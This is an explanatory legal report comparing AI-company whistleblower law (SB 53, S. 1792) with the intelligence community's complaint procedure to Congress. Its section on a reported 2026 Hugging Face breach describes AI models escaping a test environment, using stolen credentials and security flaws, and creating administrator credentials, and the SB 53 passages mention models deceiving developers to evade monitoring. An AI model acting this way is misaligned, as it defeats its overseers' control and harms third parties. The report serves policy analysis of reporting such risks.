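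### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and some of its duties apply only to large ones, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that on 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Google's revenue is far above $500 million, but it was not listed because nobody outside the company could show that it had passed the computing threshold for frontier developers. More companies have probably passed it since January, but developers rarely publish how much computing they use. An engineer at a company not on LawAI's list may need internal records to find out whether SB 53 applies.

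Within a frontier developer, SB 53 treats employees differently according to their jobs. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking and SB 53 is now a law that a developer can break. An employee could report, for example, that the company:

- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
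- did not follow its own published safety framework, if it is a large developer.

Once a large developer publishes a framework that promises a certain test before release, skipping that test violates the law, and any employee may report it. Employees have less to report if the framework is vague.

Only covered employees may report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. Who is covered depends on the meaning of a critical safety incident, which SB 53 divides into four kinds. Three involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test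 that the developer designed to provoke it does not count.

LawAI says it is unclear how many employees this covers. On a broad reading, it includes anyone responsible for information security, because unauthorised access to the weights is one kind of incident. On a narrow reading, it may include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI's case for the broad reading uses a definition in which loss of property is enough to make such access an incident. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyses the bill as amended on 5 September, lists only death or bodily injury. That wording makes it harder for ordinary security staff to claim that they are covered.

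Contractors have no protection under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill covered them, and the committee lists their removal among the changes the bill's author made to address opponents' concerns. LawAI considers this a serious gap because frontier companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A long-term contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee. The outside organisations that evaluate models for developers have no protection either.

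### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", in the words of the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The harm has to come from a model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
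2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gang directs a model to attack hospitals, the attack does not meet the second condition, however many patients die, because people control it. LawAI notes this limit. A similar attack by a model acting on its own would count if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

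The deaths or damage must also arise from "a single incident". LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths, but at different times and through separate channels. Each event might fall below the threshold, so an employee might not be able to report the danger as a catastrophic risk.

The Assembly committee's analysis lists further exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, or from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value is not property damage, so a model that caused a $100 billion loss in the stock market would not meet the damage threshold on that ground alone.

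The risk also does not count if it comes from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can still kill people, and cites the nuclear weapons tests in Nevada. An engineer who believes that a lawful military use of the company's model could cause mass casualties cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk test. The danger test for intelligence employees in Title VI has no exception for lawful programmes, and most of what these employees report concerns the government's own activities.

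Under SB 53, employees need only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, a standard that LawAI considers favourable to whistleblowers. Luskin also argues that employees would have to show that the risk actually meets that description, a higher standard than good faith, but the text does not require this. SB 53 is inconsistent, however, because a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the anti-retaliation section if the company punished them.

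### What the federal proposals would cover

S. 1792 would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The bill defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Neither definition includes a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

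If an employee reports a danger to a regulator within hours of discovering it, the company could argue that it had little time to act and that there was not yet a "failure to appropriately respond." The other half of the definition covers only federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would not qualify unless it also broke a federal rule or left a serious danger unaddressed.

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit the nearly identical defence-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already included them. AIWI supports the bill but notes that best practice would also protect people other than employees and contractors.

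The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft before the U.S. Congress, covers the same people but a different set of subjects. It defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. It also covers any other lawful disclosure under two paragraphs of the federal civil service code, one of which contains the 1989 Act's list of protected subjects, including danger to public health or safety. If a court applied the whole list to AI workers, they could report gross mismanagement and dangers that break no law. But those paragraphs concern federal employees and job applicants, so a company could argue that they don't protect private workers. Repeating the danger test in the draft itself would make clear that AI workers can report such dangers.

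The draft could also take away protection that Californians have now. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 would survive because it is a general law. But SB 53's duties on developers might become unenforceable, and its protection for reports of catastrophic risk might be lost with them. The draft's own definition of catastrophic risk omits the single-incident rule, but the draft uses it to set companies' duties, not to decide which reports the law protects.

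### Two risks under the four tests

Suppose a safety engineer identifies two dangers in a model. The first has a 2 percent chance of killing 3,000 people, and the second has a 90 percent chance of killing 40. The expected death toll is 60 for the first (0.02 × 3,000) and 36 for the second (0.9 × 40). Most people would want the company to deal with both.

| Test | 2% chance of 3,000 deaths | 90% chance of 40 deaths |
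|---|---|---|
| Violation of law | Only if the company has broken a law | Only if the company has broken a law |
| Substantial and specific danger | Probably, though the low probability gives the company an argument | Almost certainly |
| Urgent concern | Only if the danger relates to a federal intelligence activity | Only if the danger relates to a federal intelligence activity |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is material, arises from one incident and is of a listed kind | No, unless injuries or damage take it over a threshold |

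The numbers are irrelevant under the violation test, and nothing in the example as described breaks a law. If the company had publicly called either danger negligible when it knew otherwise, the engineer could report the false statement, provided it concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The second risk, a 90 percent chance of 40 deaths, meets the danger test more easily because it is both likely and serious under *Chambers*. The company could call the first risk, a 2 percent chance of 3,000 deaths, improbable, although the number of possible deaths is a strong reply. S. 1792 would help the engineer report the first risk because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose".

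SB 53 more readily covers the first risk, even though it is 45 times less likely to happen. Its toll of 3,000 is well above the threshold, so the engineer would mainly need to show reasonable cause to believe that a 2 percent risk is "material", which could be disputed. The second risk does not qualify because its toll of 40 does not exceed 50. But the threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so another 11 people with serious injuries would raise the total to 51 and bring the risk within the law.

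A real estimate would also be less exact than "40 deaths". If the engineer thought 40 was the most likely toll but saw a 2 percent chance of more than 50, that chance could itself count as a catastrophic risk, for the same reason the first risk does. The threshold is therefore less strict than LawAI's example of a 49-death risk suggests, but an employee might need to estimate how likely different death tolls are before knowing whether the law protects them.

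Whether a danger qualifies as an urgent concern depends on where the model is used. If an intelligence agency used it to choose surveillance targets, for example, an agency employee could report either of these dangers as a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, with no minimum number of deaths. A danger in a consumer chatbot would not qualify, however large it was.

### The Hugging Face breach

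Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 after starting in a test environment with no direct internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that they moved through OpenAI's corporate network to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and security flaws to access Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes AI agents that gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another internal model used signing-key material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, including one that tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

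Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen such signs and told California's attorney general, before the breach, that the test environment could not contain the models. The engineer's best chance of showing a violation of law would have been to cite OpenAI's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to follow those frameworks. If OpenAI had promised containment measures that this environment lacked, any employee could have reported the violation. The engineer might have had no violation to report if the framework was vague.

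To report a catastrophic risk instead, the engineer would have had to be a covered employee. Someone who designed the containment probably was, but an infrastructure engineer who noticed strange activity on a server might not have been. The danger was of a kind the law lists, since the models could escape their developer's control. It would have been harder to show that the danger was large enough, because access to another company's datasets and credentials does not by itself come close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legal test is what was foreseeable, not what later happened, so the engineer could have argued that models able to gain this access could do far more harm with the stolen credentials. OpenAI could have replied that this was speculation.

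S. 1792 would have given the engineer a better claim. The engineer could have described a specific weakness in a specific environment and cited the earlier incidents as evidence that the company was not responding appropriately. The report might also have concerned a security vulnerability, if the same weakness could have let someone take an advanced model. A break-in at another company might not count as a danger to "public safety" or "national security", but the engineer could reasonably argue that a model able to attack outside systems on its own endangers both.

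An employee of a private company testing its own model could not have used the urgent-concern procedure. But if an intelligence agency had run the same test as part of its cyber operations, an agency employee could have reported the poor containment to an inspector general as a serious deficiency. The agency employee would have had a clearer right to report the problem than an AI engineer has in California.

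### The argument for a narrow law

LawAI sees an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, because the people responsible for addressing critical safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge the danger, and their reports should be better informed. A narrow definition may also keep out policy disputes. Employees of AI companies disagree about how fast to develop the technology and when a model is ready for release. Under a loose test, anyone who lost such an argument could call the decision dangerous and claim protection. Government officials would have to search these complaints for the serious ones, and more confidential information would leave the company.

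However, a person's job is a poor guide to what they know. The 2019 complainant learned of the President's call secondhand. Atkinson still found the complaint credible, although his review also found "some indicia of an arguable political bias". In AI companies, the contractors who attack a model to find its weaknesses may know more about a danger than the covered employees who read their reports, but SB 53 protects only the employees. The reasonable cause requirement already excludes people who lack the facts to support a warning.

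The threshold of 50 people does not improve the quality of reports, because it excludes reports of a well-documented danger to 40 people but allows reports of a much less certain danger to 3,000. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects employees who report a danger of significant harm to even one person. LawAI also worries that employees who cannot tell whether a risk is large enough will not report it.

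The concern about policy disputes is stronger, but intelligence law addresses it by leaving differences of opinion about public policy out of the definition of an urgent concern, without counting deaths or excluding contractors. Congress could add a similar exclusion to S. 1792 for disagreements over a company's strategy or pace of development, and keep the bill's danger test and its coverage of contractors.

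## How an intelligence complaint reaches Congress, and who can stop it

Under the ICWPA, a complaint that meets the definition of an urgent concern goes to an inspector general and then to the head of an agency, who may be the person accused, before it reaches Congress. Congress designed this route in 1998 as a compromise with the White House, which claimed the right to decide which secrets government employees could take to Congress.

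### The bargain of 1998

Before the ICWPA, intelligence employees who wanted to tell Congress about wrongdoing could ask their managers for permission or approach the intelligence committees without it. Few did either, according to the House Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). Managers discouraged unauthorised approaches but, as far as the committee knew, did not punish the employees who made them.

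The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel contradicted this understanding in November 1996. A State Department official had allegedly given secrets to a member of the House committee without permission. When a panel reviewing the case asked for the office's opinion, it replied that the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information. On this view, no Act of Congress could give a junior official the right to take classified information to a member of Congress without approval.

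Congress answered that the Constitution makes national security a shared responsibility, so it had a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the intelligence agencies. "Need to know" is the test a person with a clearance must meet before seeing a particular secret. The Senate wanted to require the president to tell employees that no law barred them from giving classified evidence of wrongdoing to an appropriate committee, but the administration threatened a veto. In March 1998 the Senate passed a similar bill 93 to 1, and the administration threatened to veto that too.

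Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, looked for a procedure that both sides could accept. Committee members and staff asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems, and also talked to agency psychologists. They heard that officers were reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside. Officers wanted a recognised channel inside their own agency that would keep secrets safe and protect their careers from official and unofficial harm. Inspectors general already reported serious problems to Congress through the heads of their agencies, so Goss proposed the same path for employees' complaints.

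Goss's first draft also let an agency head block a complaint in exceptional circumstances. Administration witnesses considered this power essential. The CIA's general counsel worried that if the president had disclosed a covert operation only to a few congressional leaders, a whistleblower might reveal it to other members or to uncleared staff. He also worried that a disclosure could alert an employee under FBI investigation for spying. A State Department lawyer pointed out that a leak could have wrecked Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with China. Other witnesses called the power an unprecedented surrender by Congress. Goss removed it, and the committee expected agency heads to raise such worries with it in person.

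Under the resulting compromise, the executive branch normally sees a complaint before Congress does, may add comments, and controls how the employee handles the secrets in it. Congress gets the complaint, and the procedure gives no official an express power to withhold it. Neither side gave up its constitutional position. The committee modelled the procedure on the Inspector General Act of 1978, whose drafters had deliberately left claims of presidential privilege for the two branches to argue case by case. The branches argued over privilege again in 2019 and 2026.

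### The steps

ODNI's *An overview of whistleblowing and whistleblower protections* directs employees to their own agency's inspector general or to the ICIG's hotline. The three laws that set out the procedure have much the same steps. For a complaint to the ICIG, the rules are in the U.S. Code, under *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*:

1. The employee reports the concern in writing. Contractors' employees can do so too, and so can former employees if the matter relates to their time in the job. The ICIG must give reasonable help, and must write down a spoken complaint if the employee cannot submit a written one.
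2. The employee confirms to the ICIG that they intend to report the matter to Congress.
3. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the ICIG decides whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the DNI with a notice of the decision.
4. Within seven days of receiving it, the DNI forwards it to the two intelligence committees, with any comments.
5. If the ICIG does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact either committee directly. Before doing so, the employee must give the DNI, through the ICIG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress. The employee must then obtain and follow the DNI's direction on how to make contact securely.

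The ICIG must tell the employee about each action within three days. No court can review what the ICIG or the DNI does at any of these steps.

The employee's confirmation in step 2 separates this procedure from an ordinary hotline complaint. The ICIG can investigate a complaint from anyone about lawbreaking, mismanagement or danger within the DNI's responsibilities, but does not have to send every complaint to Congress. DeVine, writing in March 2024, counted the 14 days from the inspector general's receipt of the complaint. The 14 days now run from the employee's confirmation, so an employee who does not know about that step could wait for months with no deadline in effect.

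Fourteen days gives an inspector general time for only a quick check, so Congress receives the allegation before most of the investigation is done. The House committee's version of the bill allowed 60 days, and even then the committee wanted inspectors general to have "only a limited ability" to judge whether an allegation was credible. It also intended that the employee alone would decide whether the inspector general had passed the complaint on accurately.

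The final step, in which the DNI gives the employee security guidance, allows the DNI the most room to cause delay. The guidance has an ordinary purpose, such as telling the employee to bring documents only to a committee's secure room and to speak only to staff with a particular clearance. In 1998 the House committee expected employees to be able to give notice and get this guidance anonymously. The law sets deadlines for the credibility decision, for forwarding the complaint and for keeping the employee informed, but none for the guidance. If the DNI never replies, the employee has no authorised way to deliver the complaint.

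An employee could still go to the committees without using this procedure. The House committee described the procedure as an additional route, and Title VI, the 2014 law against reprisal, protects disclosures to the intelligence committees and their members. But without guidance, the employee would have to decide alone how to handle the classified material, and could lose their clearance or be prosecuted for a mistake.

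### People who can block or delay a complaint

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Decide that the complaint does not appear credible | The employee can contact the committees, after giving notice and getting guidance |
| DNI | Give no security guidance | The law requires guidance but sets no deadline |
| DNI | Keep a complaint that the ICIG has sent on | The seven-day deadline, and the ICIG's duty to report unresolved disputes to the committees |
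| DNI | Stop an ICIG investigation to protect vital national security interests | The DNI must give the committees reasons within seven days, and the ICIG may comment on them |
| President | Claim executive privilege over the complaint or the evidence behind it | Negotiation with Congress |
| President | Remove the ICIG | 30 days' written notice to the committees, with detailed reasons |

The employee has a right to contact the committees directly if the inspector general rejects the complaint or forwards it inaccurately. The law does not clearly give the employee that right if the inspector general finds the complaint credible and forwards it properly, but the DNI then withholds it from Congress. The House Intelligence Committee's 1998 report described this right more broadly, as applying whenever a complaint had not reached Congress, but the bill's wording was narrower, and so is the current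 law.

In 2019 the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Atkinson, then the ICIG, found the complaint credible within the 14 days, which ended on 26 August, so Maguire should have forwarded it by 2 September. DeVine recounts that Maguire first asked the White House Counsel's Office whether the call was covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. The office replied that the privilege covered much of the complaint. Maguire forwarded the complaint on 25 September, after the administration had released a record of the call and 44 days after the ICIG's office had received the complaint.

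Congress learned that the complaint existed because Atkinson notified the intelligence committees of his dispute with the DNI. The ICIG must do this immediately for any dispute with the DNI that he cannot resolve. Employees have a narrower power to tell any member of the intelligence committees, or committee staff, that they have made a complaint and when they made it. Neither the ICIG nor the employee needs the DNI's permission, so a committee can at least learn that a complaint exists and ask for it.

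The ICIG's law has no conflict-of-interest procedure for complaints about the DNI. A complaint to the ICIG about the DNI goes to the DNI, who comments on it and forwards it to Congress, or issues the security guidance if the ICIG has rejected it. At other agencies, heads who decide that a complaint gives them a conflict of interest return it to the inspector general, who sends it to Congress through the Secretary of Defense for the four defence intelligence agencies and through the DNI for the rest. This safeguard is weak because the accused official decides whether there is a conflict.

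The DNI also has some influence over the ICIG's work. Under the U.S. Code, the ICIG works under the DNI's "general supervision" and cannot issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, to an intelligence agency. The ICIG has a right to see all relevant records, and an agency cannot withhold them simply because they are highly classified. If an agency withholds them anyway, the ICIG's remedy is to report the refusal to the committees. That takes time, and an inspector general has only 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible.

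### How many complaints there are

In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office expected the new procedure to produce only a slight increase in complaints to inspectors general. In 2020 GAO reviewed six intelligence inspectors general, including the ICIG. The six offices had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. The average time to complete an investigation ranged from 113 to 410 days across the offices. Another 87 investigations were still open in August 2019, after an average of 589 days. GAO made 23 recommendations, including setting targets for how long investigations should take and improving quality checks.

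These figures help explain why Congress gave urgent concerns a separate route. An employee with an ordinary complaint at the slowest of these offices could wait more than a year for the outcome, and most complaints did not lead to an investigation. A credible urgent concern should reach the committees within three weeks of the employee's confirmation, whether or not the inspector general has begun to investigate.

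The number of complaints that become urgent concerns is harder to determine. Every six months, the ICIG sends a report on the office's work to the DNI, who has 30 days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The law requires each report to include, among other things, the subject of every investigation and whether the ICIG had full access to information. It does not require the number of hotline complaints, the number that employees wanted to take to Congress, or the number that the ICIG found credible. An inspector general may choose to publish these figures, but a successor could stop doing so.

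Even a complete count of urgent concerns would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that serious wrongdoing is rare, that managers fix problems early, or that employees are afraid to report. The number of complaints inspectors general reject, and how long rejected complainants wait for security guidance, would show more clearly whether the route works.

### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

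In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. According to press reports, it alleged that she had restricted access to an intelligence report for political reasons. An acting inspector general assessed the complaint. Congress did not see it until February 2026, when the ICIG showed it to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee).

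Accounts of the delay differ. In a letter to Gabbard, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, put it at "over nine months" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). The letter's own dates, May 2025 and 2 February 2026, give a delay of anywhere from eight months and two days to nine months and one day, so it exceeded nine months only if the employee filed on 1 May. The table below uses 31 May, the filing date most favourable to Gabbard, and assumes that the employee confirmed an intention to go to Congress that day.

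| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Latest possible date of filing |
| 13 June 2025 | End of the 14 days for the credibility decision |
| 20 June 2025 | End of the seven days for the DNI to forward a credible complaint |
| 2 February 2026 | The ICIG makes the complaint available to the Gang of Eight |
| 24 February 2026 | Warner and Himes write that Gabbard has still not given the employee security guidance |

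The complaint therefore reached members of Congress more than seven months after a 21-day timetable would have delivered it. That timetable may not have applied, depending on how the ICIG's office judged the complaint. Warner and Himes relied on the provision for direct contact, and stressed that the DNI must give guidance even when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible. They did not argue that Gabbard had missed the seven-day deadline for forwarding a credible complaint.

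The 21 days arguably applied anyway, but DeVine treats the DNI's duty to forward complaints as covering only credible ones, and that reading makes better sense of the whole procedure. Employees would seldom need a separate right to take rejected complaints to Congress if the DNI already had to send them. Read literally, though, the duty does cover rejected complaints. After deciding whether a complaint appears credible, the ICIG must send the DNI "a notice of that determination, together with the complaint", and the DNI must forward what the ICIG sends. The House committee's 1998 bill, by contrast, expressly limited forwarding to complaints that the inspector general found credible.

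If only the direct-contact provision applied, Gabbard owed the employee guidance but had no deadline for giving it. A lawyer could argue that she still had to act within a reasonable time, and eight months is hard to defend for instructions on secure contact. But the employee would struggle to get a court to decide, because the law bars judicial review of the DNI's actions under the procedure, and the employee would have to persuade a judge that a failure to act is not an "action".

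Gabbard denied obstructing the complaint, while the complainant's lawyer accused her of stalling it. Warner and Himes quote part of her explanation from a letter the ICIG sent to Congress with the complaint. She claimed that Charles Newman, then her acting general counsel, "had never informed" her that she still had to provide guidance. The ICIG gave this as one of several reasons for the delay. If her claim is accurate, the employee's access to Congress depended on whether a lawyer working for the accused official told that official about a legal duty. The claim also does not explain why, by the two Democrats' account, the employee still had no guidance three weeks after Congress received the complaint.

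Christopher Fox, who had become inspector general by the time Congress received the complaint, thought it was probably not an urgent concern. Since 2022, the inspector general has had sole authority within the executive branch to decide that question, so his view supports an argument that the procedure, including the duty to give guidance, never applied. But Gabbard reportedly explained that nobody had told her about the requirement, not that there wasn't one. The argument also fits poorly with DeVine's reading of the 1998 Act's purpose.

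When a DNI forwards a complaint, the law provides for it to go to the intelligence committees. In February 2026, only the Gang of Eight, made up of the committees' senior members and the party leaders, received the complaint, and Warner and Himes said the version they saw was heavily redacted. In 1998, the CIA's general counsel had asked for a power to keep the most sensitive complaints within a small group of leaders, but Goss refused to write it into the law. The 2026 release limited access in much the same way as that power would have.

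Members of the group then asked for the intelligence report the complaint referred to. Gabbard's office answered that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report, and asked whether the president had asserted the privilege himself, when, and on what basis. They said they could not confirm press reports that the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. If those press reports were true, they argued, privilege could not apply, because it normally protects the deliberations of the president and senior advisers, and Kushner was not a senior official.

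The law gives an employee a way to deliver a complaint to Congress, but it does not require that Congress also receive the evidence behind it. Without the underlying report, the Gang of Eight could read the employee's allegations but could not easily check them.

Gabbard was leaving her post as DNI by 19 June 2026, when *Gabbard spotlights Fauci, COVID-origin questions in final act as intelligence chief* (Schmad, 2026) reported on documents she had released. Jay Clayton was DNI by August. The duty to give guidance belongs to whoever holds the office, so Clayton became responsible for any guidance still outstanding.

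### Inspectors general since January 2025

Since the changes that followed the 2019 dispute, the procedure has depended heavily on inspectors general being willing to forward a complaint that embarrasses the DNI or the president, so it matters how easily a president can replace an inspector general.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general. They included the inspector general of the Defense Department, whose office handles complaints from the NSA and three other defence intelligence agencies. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he did not. *Undoing Accountability*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes Trump's actions towards inspectors general as "attacks". In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the removals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors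 general, partly because Trump could then have given notice and removed them again.

The ICIG has the same formal protection. Only the president can remove the ICIG, and must first give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons". Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, months after Atkinson told the committees about the Ukraine complaint. Congress tightened the wording of the notice requirement in December 2022. The requirement gives Congress a month to object, but the president does not need its consent. The 2025 ruling suggests that a president who ignores the requirement may face no practical consequence.

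An acting ICIG may be more exposed to pressure, because they may hope for the permanent job or expect to return to a more junior one under the same leadership. When the post is vacant, the ICIG's deputy normally takes over. After 30 days' notice, the president can instead choose someone from any inspector general's office who meets experience and rank requirements. An acting ICIG was in office when the complaint against Gabbard arrived, and had to judge an allegation against the DNI, who supervises the office.

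The acting ICIG may still have reached the right conclusion about the complaint. Fox, whom the Senate had confirmed, was also sceptical of it, although Trump had appointed him. But the removals weaken the assurance the system offers employees, because someone deciding whether to report a senior official has to trust that the inspector general can anger that official without being removed.

### What Congress has changed since 2024

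The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), which became law in December 2024, made it safer to take classified information to the ICIG. An earlier version of the U.S. Code let the ICIG receive complaints from anyone but did not address people who lacked clearance for the information they were reporting. The law now treats such a report as authorised if the person otherwise follows the security rules, so it does not breach a nondisclosure agreement or the laws against unauthorised disclosure. For example, an analyst who comes across a programme she was not cleared for can describe it to the ICIG, though she still may not take documents home. The later start to the 14-day period also appears to come from this act, since it is the only one to have amended the ICIG's law since DeVine wrote.

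The following year's act, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, did nothing for whistleblowers who use this route. No section title in its intelligence division mentions whistleblowers, and the statute governing the ICIG was unchanged in November 2026.

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved by 14 votes to three in May 2026, would set the missing deadline. Under section 306, an employee would no longer need the DNI's direction if the DNI had not given it within seven days of receiving the employee's statement. If the DNI received a statement on 1 June and gave no direction, the employee could contact the committees from 9 June. The same rule would apply to the CIA director.

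This is a better remedy than a deadline alone, because a DNI who missed a deadline would still hold the guidance the employee needed, and no court could order its release. Section 306 instead takes away the DNI's control after a week, so the DNI no longer benefits from staying silent. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide guidance within seven days, but the bill's text imposes no such duty on them.

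Section 306 has gaps. It amends the laws for the ICIG and the CIA but not the third law, which covers the inspectors general of other agencies. An NSA employee who complained through the Defense Department's inspector general would still have to wait for guidance, although the employee could choose the ICIG instead. The section also does not solve the 2019 problem, because it does not let an employee go directly to Congress when an inspector general finds a complaint credible but the DNI withholds it. And it would not help Congress obtain evidence that a president claims is privileged.

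The House committee's bill focuses on other powers. It would give the ICIG more law enforcement authority to investigate fraud, waste and abuse, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Section 306 will become law only if negotiators kept it in the intelligence division of the merged defence bill and Congress passes that bill.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed section 306 as an answer to a problem he had long tried to fix. But he voted against the bill, partly because of a dispute over its classified section. In his minority views, printed with the committee's report, he objected that the bill left out whistleblower protections the committee had approved in earlier years, some of them five years in a row. His amendment to restore them failed nine to eight, with every Republican on the committee against it.

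Wyden also objected to the basic design of the 1998 law because some whistleblowers fear retaliation and do not want the DNI or the CIA director to see the details of their complaints. Section 306 would let them reach Congress sooner, but they would still have to send the director a statement of the complaint first.

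## Where an AI employee's warning goes

An intelligence employee with an urgent concern has one route for reporting it, through an inspector general to two committees of Congress. California's SB 53 lets a covered AI employee take a warning about a catastrophic risk to a manager, an anonymous company process, the Attorney General or a federal authority, in any order. But neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority has a clear duty to investigate a danger when no law has been broken.

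Employees can report a concern through internal channels, within the organisation, or through external ones, such as a regulator or a legislator. A statute that names a recipient permits employees to report there, but the recipient may lack the power to demand documents or delay a release, or the staff to understand a safety evaluation. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that any office receiving AI reports employ technical experts or have ready access to them. They consider it as important to have an agency that can act on reports as to have whistleblower protections.

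### Inside the company

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to a person with authority over them, usually a manager, or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous process. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The covered employee reports a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A good-faith belief is enough to use the process.
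2. Every month, the company tells the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person.

The exception for an accused executive does not stop the company from showing that person the report. It is still better than the intelligence procedure, which sends a complaint about the DNI to the DNI.

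The SB 53 process can also be slow. If an employee reports a danger from an unreleased model on 2 January, the first update is due in early February, but the directors might not see the report until the end of March. In the intelligence community, a credible urgent concern should reach Congress within 21 days. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and has no faster path to the board in an emergency, so a company could release the model before its directors had read the warning.

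LawAI values the quarterly reports because they let the board check how well the process works, but it doubts that the process will keep the employees who use it anonymous. If only covered employees can use it, the company has a short list of suspects, and SB 53 does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify who made a report. An engineer who reports a flaw that only five people knew about has little anonymity, even if the software is secure.

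SB 53 also lets the company decide who runs the process, as long as the process is "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could choose its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. Ganz and Koch recommend keeping the process independent of the legal team and executive management, ideally under the board.

Ganz and Koch warn of another weakness. An employer may dismiss a safety researcher's report as "duty speech", arguing that the researcher was only doing the job, not blowing the whistle. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, rules out this argument for reports of lawbreaking, because it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties. SB 53's section on catastrophic risk has no such wording. A court would probably reject the argument there too, since SB 53 defines covered employees as people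 whose jobs involve such risks, but a company could still make an employee litigate it.

### The state and federal recipients

A covered employee does not have to report inside the company first. "Attorney General" in SB 53 probably means California's, because the law requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature on employees' warnings. Luskin objects that the law does not specify whether it means the state or federal one, but this matters little in practice, since the U.S. Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

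California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, established under Labor Code section 1102.7, for reports of lawbreaking and of companies breaching their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report catastrophic risks too. The Attorney General must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". A report of tax fraud would go to a tax agency, but it is unclear which agency should receive a report that a model could help someone make a pathogen if the company has obeyed every law.

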